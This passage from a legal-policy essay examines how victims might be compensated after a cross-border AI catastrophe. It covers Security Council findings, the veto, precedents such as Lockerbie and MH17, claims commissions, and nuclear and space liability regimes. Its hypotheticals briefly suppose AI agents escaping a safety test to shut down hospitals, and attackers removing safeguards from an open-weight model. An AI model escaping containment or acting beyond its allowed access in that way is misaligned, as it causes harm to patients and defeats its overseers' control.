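National courts can decide what companies A, B and C owe, but a finding like the one against Iraq would have to come from the Security Council. The third premise of the prediction about AI is that the Council would be unable to make one. Lawyers disagree about whether the Charter gives it the power. Even if it does, the Council would have to treat the event as a threat to the peace, name a state that had broken an international obligation, and find nine votes in favour with no permanent member against. Victims would then be paid only if the named state accepted the finding or other states made it pay.

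### Naming a culprit

The Council has wide discretion over what counts as a threat to the peace, and it has applied the label to events far removed from war. In September 2014 it unanimously determined in Resolution 2177 that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, though the resolution was easy to support partly because it blamed nobody. An attack that shut down hospitals in forty countries would probably qualify too, whether or not anyone had ordered it. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council in September 2026 that it already "faces an unprecedented threat".

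The Council needs evidence to assign blame, and it often relies on what governments tell it. On 11 March 2004, bombs killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid. The same day, in Resolution 1530, the Council unanimously condemned the attacks as "perpetrated by the terrorist group ETA", the Basque separatists whom Spain's government had blamed. The bombers were in fact Islamist extremists. ETA owed nothing as a result of the mistake, since the Council was only condemning the attacks, but a similar mistake in a finding of liability would make the wrong party pay. The Council would therefore have good reason to wait for a forensic investigation after an AI attack, and by then the sympathy that produces unanimous votes in the first week might have faded.

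The Council could try to name company A instead of a state. Its sanctions committee for North Korea already listed a company in 2009, the arms exporter Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation, but the duty to freeze the company's assets fell on UN members. A company has not promised under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, and international law imposes few duties on companies directly, so it is unclear what rule A would be "liable under international law" for breaking.

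A resolution declaring A liable would therefore achieve little until national courts or parliaments gave it effect. The Council might order them to do so. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered every state, in Resolution 1373, to make financing terrorism a crime. An order to give foreign hospitals a right to compensation from A would go well beyond that, and it would matter most in the country where A keeps its money. Naming the company avoids the argument about whether its home state was careless, but if A keeps its money in the United States or China, that country's government can still veto the order.

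### Why a permanent member can vote on its own case

Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI but not from votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member could veto a binding finding about itself. This limit comes from a compromise that Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin reached at Yalta in February 1945. They agreed that a great power should not be able to block attempts to settle its own disputes peacefully but could veto enforcement, even against itself. An organisation that tried to coerce one of its strongest members might start the kind of war it was created to prevent.

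To get round this, the accused state's opponents might draft a weaker text under Chapter VI and insist that the accused state abstain. That state could answer that there was no "dispute", only a "situation", or that it was not a party to the dispute. Members have also largely stopped applying the abstention rule. The last clear case is usually said to be from 1960, when Argentina took no part in the vote on its complaint about Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the Crimean referendum, although the draft did not invoke Chapter VII. Even if the accused state did abstain, the Council would only have made a recommendation. A claims body could start from that, but the state would have no duty to accept it.

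The veto matters a great deal for AI because many of the leading developers are in countries that have one. The Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel calls the United States and China the two dominant players. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, while DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba are Chinese. France has Mistral, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American. Russia has no developer of similar standing, but it has used its veto to protect an ally. A catastrophe that started at a Canadian or South Korean company would be different because neither country has a veto, although an ally with a veto might protect either country.

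### Lockerbie, flight MH17 and Syria

The Council has dealt with several attacks in which the suspected government denied involvement. Three of them show how much the Council can do when its members disagree, or when the facts are less clear than they were in Kuwait.

| Date | Proposal | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 1992 | Sanctions on Libya (Resolution 748) | 10 | 0 | China and four others |
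| 12 September 2003 | End of the sanctions on Libya (Resolution 1506) | 13 | 0 | France, United States |
| 21 July 2014 | Demand for accountability over MH17 (Resolution 2166) | 15 | 0 | None |
| 29 July 2015 | Tribunal for MH17 | 11 | Russia | Angola, China, Venezuela |
| 7 August 2015 | Body to identify users of chemical weapons in Syria (Resolution 2235) | 15 | 0 | None |
| 28 February 2017 | Sanctions over chemical weapons in Syria | 9 | Bolivia, China, Russia | Egypt, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan |
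| 24 October 2017 | One-year extension for the Syria body | 11 | Bolivia, Russia | China, Kazakhstan |
| 17 November 2017 | Thirty-day extension for the Syria body | 12 | Bolivia, Russia | China |

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Nearly three years later Britain and the United States charged two Libyans and demanded that Libya surrender them, accept responsibility for the actions of its officials and pay appropriate compensation. The Council first urged Libya to respond to these demands. In March 1992, acting under Chapter VII, it ordered Libya to comply and banned flights and arms sales to the country. If two more members had abstained, the resolution would have failed even without a veto.

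The Council treated Libya's refusal to cooperate, and its failure to renounce terrorism, as the threat to the peace, and never declared that Libya had bombed the aircraft. This let members vote for sanctions without deciding who had planted the bomb. Libya handed over the suspects in 1999, and a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands convicted one of them in 2001 and acquitted the other. In August 2003 Libya wrote to the Council that it "accepts responsibility for the actions of its officials". It agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim, or $2.7 billion in all, in instalments that depended on the lifting of UN and American sanctions. The Council ended its sanctions the following month.

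The order was the reverse of Iraq's, with the sanctions first and the acceptance eleven years later. The acceptance was also rather grudging. In 2004 Libya's prime minister told the BBC that his country had paid to buy peace, and his government had to disown the remark. But the families still got most of the money, because Libya wanted to trade again and needed the Council's agreement to do so. France used the same leverage for the relatives of people killed on a French airliner in 1989, holding up the vote on ending sanctions until Libya agreed to improve their compensation.

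Lockerbie is probably the best precedent for an AI attack that a weak state denies. The Council could apply pressure once investigators had made a strong enough case that the state should answer for its agents, even without proof of the state's guilt. But Libya took almost fifteen years after the bombing to accept responsibility, whereas the Council stated Iraq's liability within 88 days of the invasion of Kuwait.

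A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. Within four days the Security Council unanimously demanded that those responsible be held to account. Russia could vote for this because the text did not name them. A year later Malaysia and four other countries proposed an international criminal tribunal. It would have tried individuals, not Russia, but the evidence already pointed to a Russian missile, and Russia vetoed the proposal.

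The states behind the proposal turned to other forums. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence. Australia and the Netherlands had also brought a case against Russia before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport. In May 2025 the council found that Russia had breached its obligations under international air law, and Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice. The ICAO council has 36 members and no veto, and a member cannot vote on a dispute to which it is a party. The council could hear the case because Russia had joined the aviation treaty decades earlier. No treaty gives a similar body power over AI accidents, so the forty countries would have no obvious equivalent after the attack on the hospitals.

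The Council agreed to an investigation of chemical attacks in Syria before it knew what the investigators would find. In August 2015 it set up a joint body with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. The new body had to identify who had used chemical weapons, whereas earlier investigators had only established whether someone had used them. By October 2016 it had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one with mustard gas.

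Russia, Syria's ally, nevertheless joined a unanimous vote to renew the body's mandate that November. But in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions. In April an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. On 24 October Russia vetoed another renewal, two days before the investigators blamed the Syrian government for that attack. Russia vetoed two more attempts to renew the mandate in November, and it lapsed.

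In June 2018 the OPCW's members replaced the body without the Council, voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself name the users of chemical weapons. Its new team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had carried out several attacks and Islamic State another. Neither body could award compensation, but both could identify the attacker, which is the hardest of the common questions after many AI attacks.

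The Syrian case suggests that a divided Council is most likely to agree to an investigation before its members know whom it will embarrass. An AI catastrophe could offer that opportunity if nobody yet knew whose model was responsible. But the investigators would have to report before their mandate expired, and a permanent member with more to fear than Russia had in 2015 might object from the start.

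### The Council and the two AI powers in late 2026

The Council first met to discuss the risks of AI in 2023. It discussed them again in 2024 and at the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). France organised a high-level meeting on 23 September 2026, and Latvia organised an open debate on conflict resolution and new technology on 24 November, as WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) had announced. Press reports on the two meetings describe speeches and mention no decision.

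Speakers in September disagreed widely about rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to constrain the technology "with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to be between governments and by consensus, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France called for an international framework and that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.

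These positions are only indirect evidence about liability, because a government can oppose global rules for its own companies and still want another government to pay for a catastrophe. But the positions do suggest that the United States would resist any text implying that the Council may judge how well the country regulates its AI developers.

Several speakers proposed measures that would help establish the facts. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast and accurate reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In the November debate, Secretary-General António Guterres said the companies that build AI systems must also be held accountable, and he warned states against using AI as a "convenient alibi" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for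 cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). As reported there, he did not propose a way to compensate anyone.

The General Assembly is also divided. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that an Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 in November to approve a Russian draft on wider access to AI, over Western opposition. The draft excludes military uses and was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

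The United States and China have made more progress with each other, although not on liability. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what information each side would share.

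VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports specialists' views on which incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, and his example is a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked its computers by accident.

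Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. That purpose could conflict with compensating victims. If American officials used the channel to tell China that an American agent had disabled Chinese hospitals, China could later quote the message as an admission. That risk might lead the United States to send fewer messages or word them more carefully. The governments could reduce the risk by agreeing that a notification is not an admission of liability. Even then, victims in the other thirty-nine countries might never see the message.

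Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had said what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. So far, the two governments have agreed to talk after an incident, but not on who would investigate it or pay for it.

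### A government attacks its neighbour

Suppose a government without a veto orders its army to disable a neighbour's power stations and hospitals with AI agents, and then sends troops across the border. The Council could call this a breach of the peace as easily as it did in August 1990. The army's use of AI would count as the state's own conduct and would break the ban on using force. If no permanent member protected the attacker, the Council could reuse paragraph 16 of Resolution 687, changing little more than the names.

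Such a finding would also make it less important to know what the AI had done. If an AI agent cut off one hospital's power and a shell destroyed another's roof, both hospitals would have suffered losses from the same unlawful invasion. The first would not need to explain how the model worked or who had trained it.

The prediction would cover this war if, say, the power cuts spread from the neighbour to other countries on its borders, because an advanced model would then have contributed to harm on the necessary scale in several countries. The objection that this is an ordinary war with AI as one of the weapons, so that the finding would really be about the invasion, has some force. But at least one plausible kind of AI catastrophe could resemble 1990 quite closely, so it is too strong to claim that no comparable finding would ever follow one.

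The resemblance weakens if the attack is covert. If the government sends only agents and denies it, the case looks more like Lockerbie, with years of investigation and sanctions before anyone pays. The resemblance weakens further if the attacker has a patron, as Syria did. Compensation also depends on the attacker having something that other states can withhold or seize, such as Iraq's oil revenue or Libya's access to foreign trade. A poor and isolated country might accept liability but have little to pay with.

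### An accident at an American or Chinese company

Suppose nobody intended any harm. AI agents escape from a safety test at A, an American company, and shut down the hospitals in forty countries. A admits within days that the agents were its own. The facts may be clearer than they were after the Lockerbie bombing, but the Council would still have to say what the United States did wrong. The claimants would have to argue that the United States had failed to supervise A with due diligence.

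The United States would almost certainly vote against a resolution declaring it liable on that basis. China would probably do the same if A were Chinese. Fu told the Council in September that technology companies should "subject themselves to regulation by law", but a government can hold that view without accepting that a state must pay when companies break the law. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate every veto, which makes vetoes more embarrassing, but the Assembly cannot overturn them.

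A permanent member may still accept a statement of the facts. In July 1988 an American warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. The United States joined the rest of the Council in voting for Resolution 616, which expressed distress at the downing of the aircraft by a missile fired from the *Vincennes* but did not mention liability. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal responsibility.

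Something similar seems to be the most the Council could do after an accident at A. It might record that A's agents had caused the damage and call for an investigation, leaving compensation to negotiation. The hospitals would then not have to prove whose system had attacked them. But the finding would not settle whether the United States or A had broken any rule, and a claims body would need another basis for deciding that.

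### An open-weight model and an unknown attacker

In the last case, unknown people download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it to attack the hospitals. India's ambassador warned the Council in November about misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state actors, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). The Council would probably condemn such an attack within hours, as it did after the Madrid bombings. But it would not know whom to declare liable, and if it guessed, it might name the wrong group, as it did when it blamed ETA for Madrid.

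Some governments might want to blame the country where the developer published the model, but such a finding would be hard to get through the Council. Fu called for more open-source AI in his September speech, and in November Bessent complained that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. China would be unlikely to accept that allowing the release of a Chinese model had been a wrongful act, and the United States would be just as unlikely to accept this about an American model.

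The Council could more easily create an investigative body like the one for Syria, since at first no member would know whether the evidence would implicate an ally. If the investigators traced the attack to a group that a small state had knowingly sheltered, the Council could demand that the state hand over the suspects and compensate the victims, and impose sanctions if it refused. If they traced the attack to a permanent member's intelligence service, that member could veto any finding, and might have let the investigators' mandate lapse before they reported. If they found only a rented server and a false name, the Council would have no state to name, so no permanent member would need to use its veto.

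## Other foundations on which a claims body can rest

If the Security Council has no state to name as responsible, or a permanent member vetoes the finding, somebody else has to settle the questions common to all the hospitals' claims. Governments, courts and legislatures have done this in several ways over the past century, most of which required either the consent of the party that would pay or a law in force before the accident. The Ukraine commission needs neither, because its members take Russia's responsibility as given, but it has no money for its awards.

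### A government accepts liability

In Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, Germany accepted responsibility for "all the loss and damage" that the Allied governments and their nationals had suffered in the First World War. In Article 232, the Allies conceded that Germany could not pay for everything and limited its debt mainly to harm to civilians and their property, so Germany accepted responsibility for much more than it had to pay for. The Allies still demanded 132 billion gold marks in 1921, and many Germans never stopped resenting the admission.

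The United States did not ratify the Treaty of Versailles. It made a separate peace with Germany in Berlin in August 1921, and a year later the two governments agreed to set up a Mixed Claims Commission. Each appointed one commissioner, and an umpire decided when they disagreed. Under the Berlin treaty, Germany was liable for American losses that its acts had caused "directly or indirectly", whereas the UNCC could pay only for direct loss.

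The two commissions nevertheless ended up with similar limits. In Administrative Decision No. II, of November 1923, the Mixed Claims Commission held that a loss could be direct or indirect so long as Germany's act was its proximate cause, meaning that a clear and unbroken chain linked the act to the loss. When a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in 1915, 128 Americans died, and their families could claim. American life insurers also claimed, because they had to pay out on the victims' policies years earlier than expected. In its *Opinions and Decision in Life-Insurance Claims*, the commission rejected the insurers' claims, reasoning that early payment under somebody else's contract was not a normal consequence of the killing. The commission also had to check that each claim was really American, and the United Nations edition of its decisions notes that it would look beyond nominal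 ownership.

Germany had accepted liability for damage its agents caused, but the commission still had to decide whether they had caused it. In July 1916 a munitions depot called Black Tom blew up in New York Harbor, and six months later a shell factory burned down in New Jersey. Germany denied that its agents were responsible, and the commission dismissed the claims in 1930 for lack of proof. The Americans kept looking for evidence and alleged that German witnesses had lied. In 1939, after the German commissioner had walked out, the commission found Germany responsible and awarded about $50 million including interest.

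This is a discouraging precedent for AI attacks. Even if a government promised to pay for anything its agents did, claimants might still spend decades proving that the operator of an AI system was one of those agents.

A promise to pay for a named company's pollution avoids that problem. In the 1920s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The farmers had no easy remedy in the courts of either country, so the US government took up their complaint. In 1931 a joint commission recommended that Canada pay $350,000 for damage up to 1932. According to EBSCO's *Arbitration Affirms National Responsibility for Pollution*, Canada accepted this figure but the United States thought it too low. In 1935 the two governments agreed that Canada would pay the $350,000 and that three arbitrators would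 rule on any later damage.

The arbitrators awarded another $78,000 for the years from 1932 to 1937, as InforMEA reports. In 1941 they found no further damage, but they held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and set rules for controlling the fumes. Because Canada had agreed to pay, they did not have to decide whether a private company's conduct counted as Canada's own, or how carefully Canada had supervised it, but they still had to decide which losses the fumes had caused. In the awards, reprinted in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (2006), they rejected a claim for local businesses whose customers had become poorer, because the connection was too remote.

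The home state of company A, which developed the model behind the attack on the hospitals, could make the same kind of promise without admitting that it had been careless. But Canada knew what it was agreeing to, since there was one smelter, everybody could see where the smoke went, and the whole bill came to $428,000. Canada could also expect American fumes to drift north in the future. A government that promised to pay for the harm A's agents caused might owe $100 billion, and it would probably want to know the amount before it agreed.

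The company itself might accept sooner. In June 2010, two months after its well began leaking into the Gulf of Mexico, BP agreed under pressure from the White House to set aside $20 billion for claims. Kenneth Feinberg, an American lawyer who specialises in such schemes, then paid more than $6 billion to about 220,000 people and businesses in a year and a half. BP had a legal reason to agree, since American law already made it liable for the spill without proof of carelessness. If A faced no such law, its lawyers would have more reason to tell it to wait.

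### The claims body decides responsibility itself

Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a border war from 1998 to 2000, and each blamed the other for starting it. Their peace agreement of December 2000 created a five-member claims commission without settling that dispute. One member, John Crook, had written an early account of the UNCC, so the commission knew that precedent well.

In August 2001 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission told the two governments that it would decide liability before damages, according to a decision published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration. It therefore began by making its own findings of responsibility. Most of them concerned the laws of war, which both sides had broken. In its *Partial Award* of December 2005, the commission also found that Eritrea had broken the ban on using force when it attacked the area around Badme in May 1998.

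Gray (2006), in *The Eritrea/Ethiopia Claims Commission Oversteps Its Boundaries*, argues that the commission should have declined to decide who had violated the rules on starting a war. The parties had not clearly agreed to give it that jurisdiction, and their peace agreement had provided for a separate body to investigate how the conflict began. Her objection would also apply to an AI claims body. If governments gave it power only to decide "claims arising from the attack", without being more specific, a state that lost could say that it had never agreed to a ruling on how it regulated its developers.

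The commission then had to decide what Eritrea owed for the unlawful attack. Under the UNCC's rules, Eritrea would have paid for nearly all the damage from fighting by either side. In July 2007 the commission chose a narrower test, proximate cause, and gave weight to whether Eritrea's leaders could reasonably have foreseen the damage. It thought the Badme attack differed in scale and character from Iraq's invasion and occupation of Kuwait. It also worried that a state which already owed compensation for all the damage it caused while obeying the laws of war would have less reason to obey them.

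An Ethiopian baker with a shop next to a barracks would therefore have had a weaker claim than a Kuwaiti baker in the same situation. He could rely on the finding that Eritrea's attack was unlawful, but he might lose if a shell hit his shop in a later phase of the war that nobody had foreseen.

According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission* page, the commission delivered 15 partial and final awards on liability, held two rounds of hearings on damages, and finished on 17 August 2009. It awarded Ethiopia about $174 million and Eritrea about $163.5 million. If the two sums had been offset against each other, Eritrea would have owed Ethiopia about $10.5 million. Neither government appears to have paid the other.

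When the cause is disputed, this arrangement works better than any finding by outsiders would. An AI claims body with engineers among its members and the power to demand logs could hold one long hearing on whose system attacked the hospitals and which companies had been careless, then apply its findings to every later claim. It could also find several parties at fault, as the commission did. The prediction about AI does not account for the possibility that the claims body could make the finding itself.

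But the body would need jurisdiction over whoever was going to pay. Eritrea and Ethiopia both had claims to bring, so each could hope to gain from the commission. A's home state would only be defending itself. It might agree to take part if its own hospitals were among the victims or if it expected to win, but otherwise it would have little reason to.

### A court decides first

On 19 December 2005, the day the commission ruled on Badme, the International Court of Justice decided a much larger case about Uganda's war in the Congo. JURIST's *ICJ rules Uganda owes DRC $325M in resource conflict reparations* (2022) lists killing and torturing civilians, training child soldiers and plundering natural resources among the wrongs for which the court held Uganda responsible. Congo had committed lesser violations against Uganda, and Ventura, in *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory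 of the Congo*, points out that the court ordered each state to compensate the other.

The 2005 judgment settled the common questions against a government that had contested them, which the Trail smelter agreement did not do. The court left the amount to negotiation. When the talks failed, it took up the question itself in 2015, and in February 2022 it awarded Congo $325 million. Panafrican News Agency gives the breakdown as $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. Uganda was to pay in five yearly instalments of $65 million, the last due on 1 September 2026.

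Congo received about 3 per cent of the more than $11 billion it had asked for, largely because of problems with the evidence. The Citizen's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DR Congo $325m as war damages* (2022) reports that Congo failed to prove Uganda's direct responsibility for more than 15,000 deaths, although hundreds of thousands of people are thought to have died in the war. The court had eased Congo's burden of proof in Ituri, the province that Uganda had occupied, by requiring Uganda to show that an injury was not due to its failures as the occupying power. For many other losses, it awarded overall sums that it considered fair, since nobody could count the burnt houses two decades later. Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* finds that this approach raises new questions about evidence and the role of judges.

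The delay probably mattered more than the method. The UNCC was collecting claims within about a year of the invasion of Kuwait, while people still had receipts and their neighbours still remembered them. If a court takes six years to find a state responsible, as this one did, somebody else needs to register the losses in the meantime.

The hospitals' governments would have trouble getting a case before the International Court of Justice. Congo and Uganda had both accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, but the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case, and China has none in force. Unless a treaty gave the court jurisdiction, neither country could be sued there over AI without its consent.

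A national court is more likely to decide liability first if the defendant is company A. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed new claimants, in some circumstances, to rely on a finding against the defendant in someone else's earlier case. One judgment that A's model had attacked the hospitals might therefore save thousands of other claimants from having to prove it again. But American judges often send foreign claimants back to their own courts. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, a New York judge sent the victims' case to India. The company settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989, before any court had decided whether it was liable.

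### Liability fixed before the accident

Legislators can settle some questions of liability before anyone knows what the accident will be. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident there without proof of fault, and victims cannot sue anyone else. If a valve fails, they claim against the operator, not the valve's maker. Making only the operator liable is the strict form of channelling. The operator remains liable after a terrorist attack, though not after an act of war.

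The operator must also carry insurance. Tran describes three layers of funding under the Paris rules: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its own state and €300 million from the participating states together. The American version, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, started with about $60 million of private insurance and a federal promise of $500 million more. It now makes roughly $16 billion available, mostly by requiring every reactor owner to contribute after a serious accident at any reactor.

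Japan had a similar law when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. The law made the operator, TEPCO, solely liable and set no upper limit. TEPCO's required cover was ¥120 billion, but compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, and the company could pay only because the government set up a body to advance it the money. Hardly anyone had to argue about who was responsible. The disputes were about whether the accident had caused particular losses, such as those of people who evacuated without a government order. A government committee wrote guidelines on this, much as the UNCC's Governing Council had on direct loss.

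Space law goes further by making states liable. IISL's *Space Liability* explains that under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, but for damage in space, it is liable only if at fault. A launching state is one that launches an object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility, so a government must answer for a private company's rocket however carefully it supervised the company. LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* adds that states launching together are jointly liable, and that the launching state's own nationals cannot claim under the treaty.

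Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada in January 1978. Canada claimed about C$6 million for finding and removing the radioactive debris. *After the Fall*, an article in the *McGill Law Journal*, notes that Canada asked only for costs beyond what it would have spent on the staff and equipment anyway, and did not ask for interest. After three rounds of talks, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million without expressly acknowledging liability. The payment was "in full and final settlement", according to the protocol reproduced in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*.

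Canada received only half the money it claimed, and the Soviet Union did not admit liability, even though the treaty imposed absolute liability, the Soviet Union acknowledged that the satellite was its own, and the claim was modest. This may be partly because the treaty defines damage as harm to people and property, which left room to argue about whether search costs counted. The hospitals could face the same objection if their equipment stopped working but was not damaged. Absolute liability did, however, spare Canada from having to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, which would have been nearly impossible without their records.

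### Who operates an AI model?

Several recent proposals would apply these rules to AI. *Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li 2025) stays closest to the existing rules and considers how to update the Liability Convention for spacecraft that make their own decisions. The proposals about AI in general need an equivalent of the nuclear operator, and they disagree about who that is.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making the developer of the underlying model strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer's liability would also be capped, perhaps at around $200 billion, and it would have to buy insurance. Trout's main reason for choosing the developer is that the more autonomous a model is, the less its users can do to prevent harm. After the attack on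 the hospitals, A would pay, and the claimants could not sue B or C.

Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's model bill for American states, also places liability first on the developer, but it differs in almost every other respect. It would not cap liability or require developers to insure. It would apply to harm that killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, destroyed more than $1 billion in property within a year or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. All the frontier developers in the "chain of development" would be jointly and severally liable. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted unexpectedly or on its own.

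The bill's definition of a frontier developer uses the same computing threshold as California's law. If B merely adapted A's model on a few servers, it would be exempt even though it had removed a safeguard, and A would have to pursue B under some other law. If the operator had used a much smaller model, the bill might make nobody liable. By outside estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2024 model V3 with about 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold.

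The bill would be useful when an unknown attacker has used an open-weight model, because the developer that released the weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, whoever caused them. Foreign hospitals might be able to sue in a state that adopted the bill, since it would apply if the model was available or accessed there. A court might hesitate to read the bill so broadly, because it is hard to see why one state's legislature should provide a remedy for forty countries.

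The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on sharing the losses from hazardous activities across borders take a different approach. The General Assembly took note of them, according to the United Nations, but they are not binding, and they cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. They would make the operator liable without proof of fault, defining the operator as whoever was in command or control of the activity when the accident happened. That definition works for a chemical plant, but for an AI agent on a rented server, the operator would be the man with the false name.

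Tran thinks that finding the right party to hold liable in such a fragmented industry may border on "the practically infeasible". Nuclear operators are large and have capital, whereas many of the companies that put AI models into products are small, especially in poorer countries. This is a good argument against B but a weaker one against A. A channelling rule needs a party that claimants can find and that has money, even if someone else is more to blame. Nuclear law, for example, makes the plant's operator pay even when the valve maker was careless. The rule can therefore be unfair. Germany and Austria objected during the negotiations on the Paris Convention that channelling would put more on operators than they could bear, and it also let negligent suppliers escape liability.

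### Caps, insurance and the countries that stay out

A developer that has insurance, or expects the government to rescue it, has less to lose from an accident and may take less care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats this as the central problem and argues that insurers can correct it, but only under the right conditions, by inspecting developers, charging careless ones more and refusing cover. Trout recommends requiring the few leading developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes, ideally from a mutual insurer that they own together, and barring each from using an insurer that covers no one else. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which did not fund the research but would presumably welcome a bigger market.

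The comparison with nuclear insurance is encouraging, because its inspectors seem to have made plants safer. But a reactor stays much the same for forty years, while AI developers replace their models every few months, so an insurer might have assessed an older model than the one that caused the accident. It could still check more stable things, such as whether a company's test environments are closed off from the internet.

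Trout defends the cap by pointing out that a bankrupt company cannot pay more than it owns, so a limit well above its wealth costs victims nothing, and mandatory insurance leaves them better off. That is right for a young company with few assets, but not for Alphabet, Google's parent, which is worth trillions of dollars and could pay far more than $200 billion.

The amounts in existing schemes are also much lower. If the hospitals and other victims lost $100 billion and the available money matched the €1.5 billion under the Paris rules, a hospital with a proven loss of $40 million would receive well under $1 million. Uncapped liability, as in Tsalidis's bill, avoids this only if A is rich. Somebody still has to insure or guarantee whatever A cannot pay, as the state did after Fukushima.

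States may also refuse to join. Tran notes that China has remained outside both the Paris and Vienna systems, and that the two operated separately until the late 1980s, so an accident in one group of countries did not necessarily bring compensation in the other. The dispute over who should pay for a neighbour's risky plant would probably recur with AI, since some countries build frontier models and most do not. Rivalry between the United States and China would make it harder to settle.

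The Liability Convention gives some reason to doubt this pessimism. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined it during the Cold War, although as the main launching states they were the most likely to have to pay. Each was also exposed to damage from the other's satellites, and the likely damage seemed small. The first reason applies to AI today, because American and Chinese hospitals are exposed to agents from both countries. But the likely damage does not seem small, at least for the kind of accident that the prediction is about.

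### Paying without blaming anyone

Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States enacted a law that limited the airlines' liability and created a fund for the victims. According to FindLaw's *The Special Master's Report on the September 11th Victims Compensation Fund*, Congress hoped to keep the airlines in business, and anyone who claimed from the fund gave up the right to sue. A widow had to show that her husband had died in the attacks and the losses his death had caused her, but she did not have to prove that an airline had been careless or that a particular group had planned the attacks.

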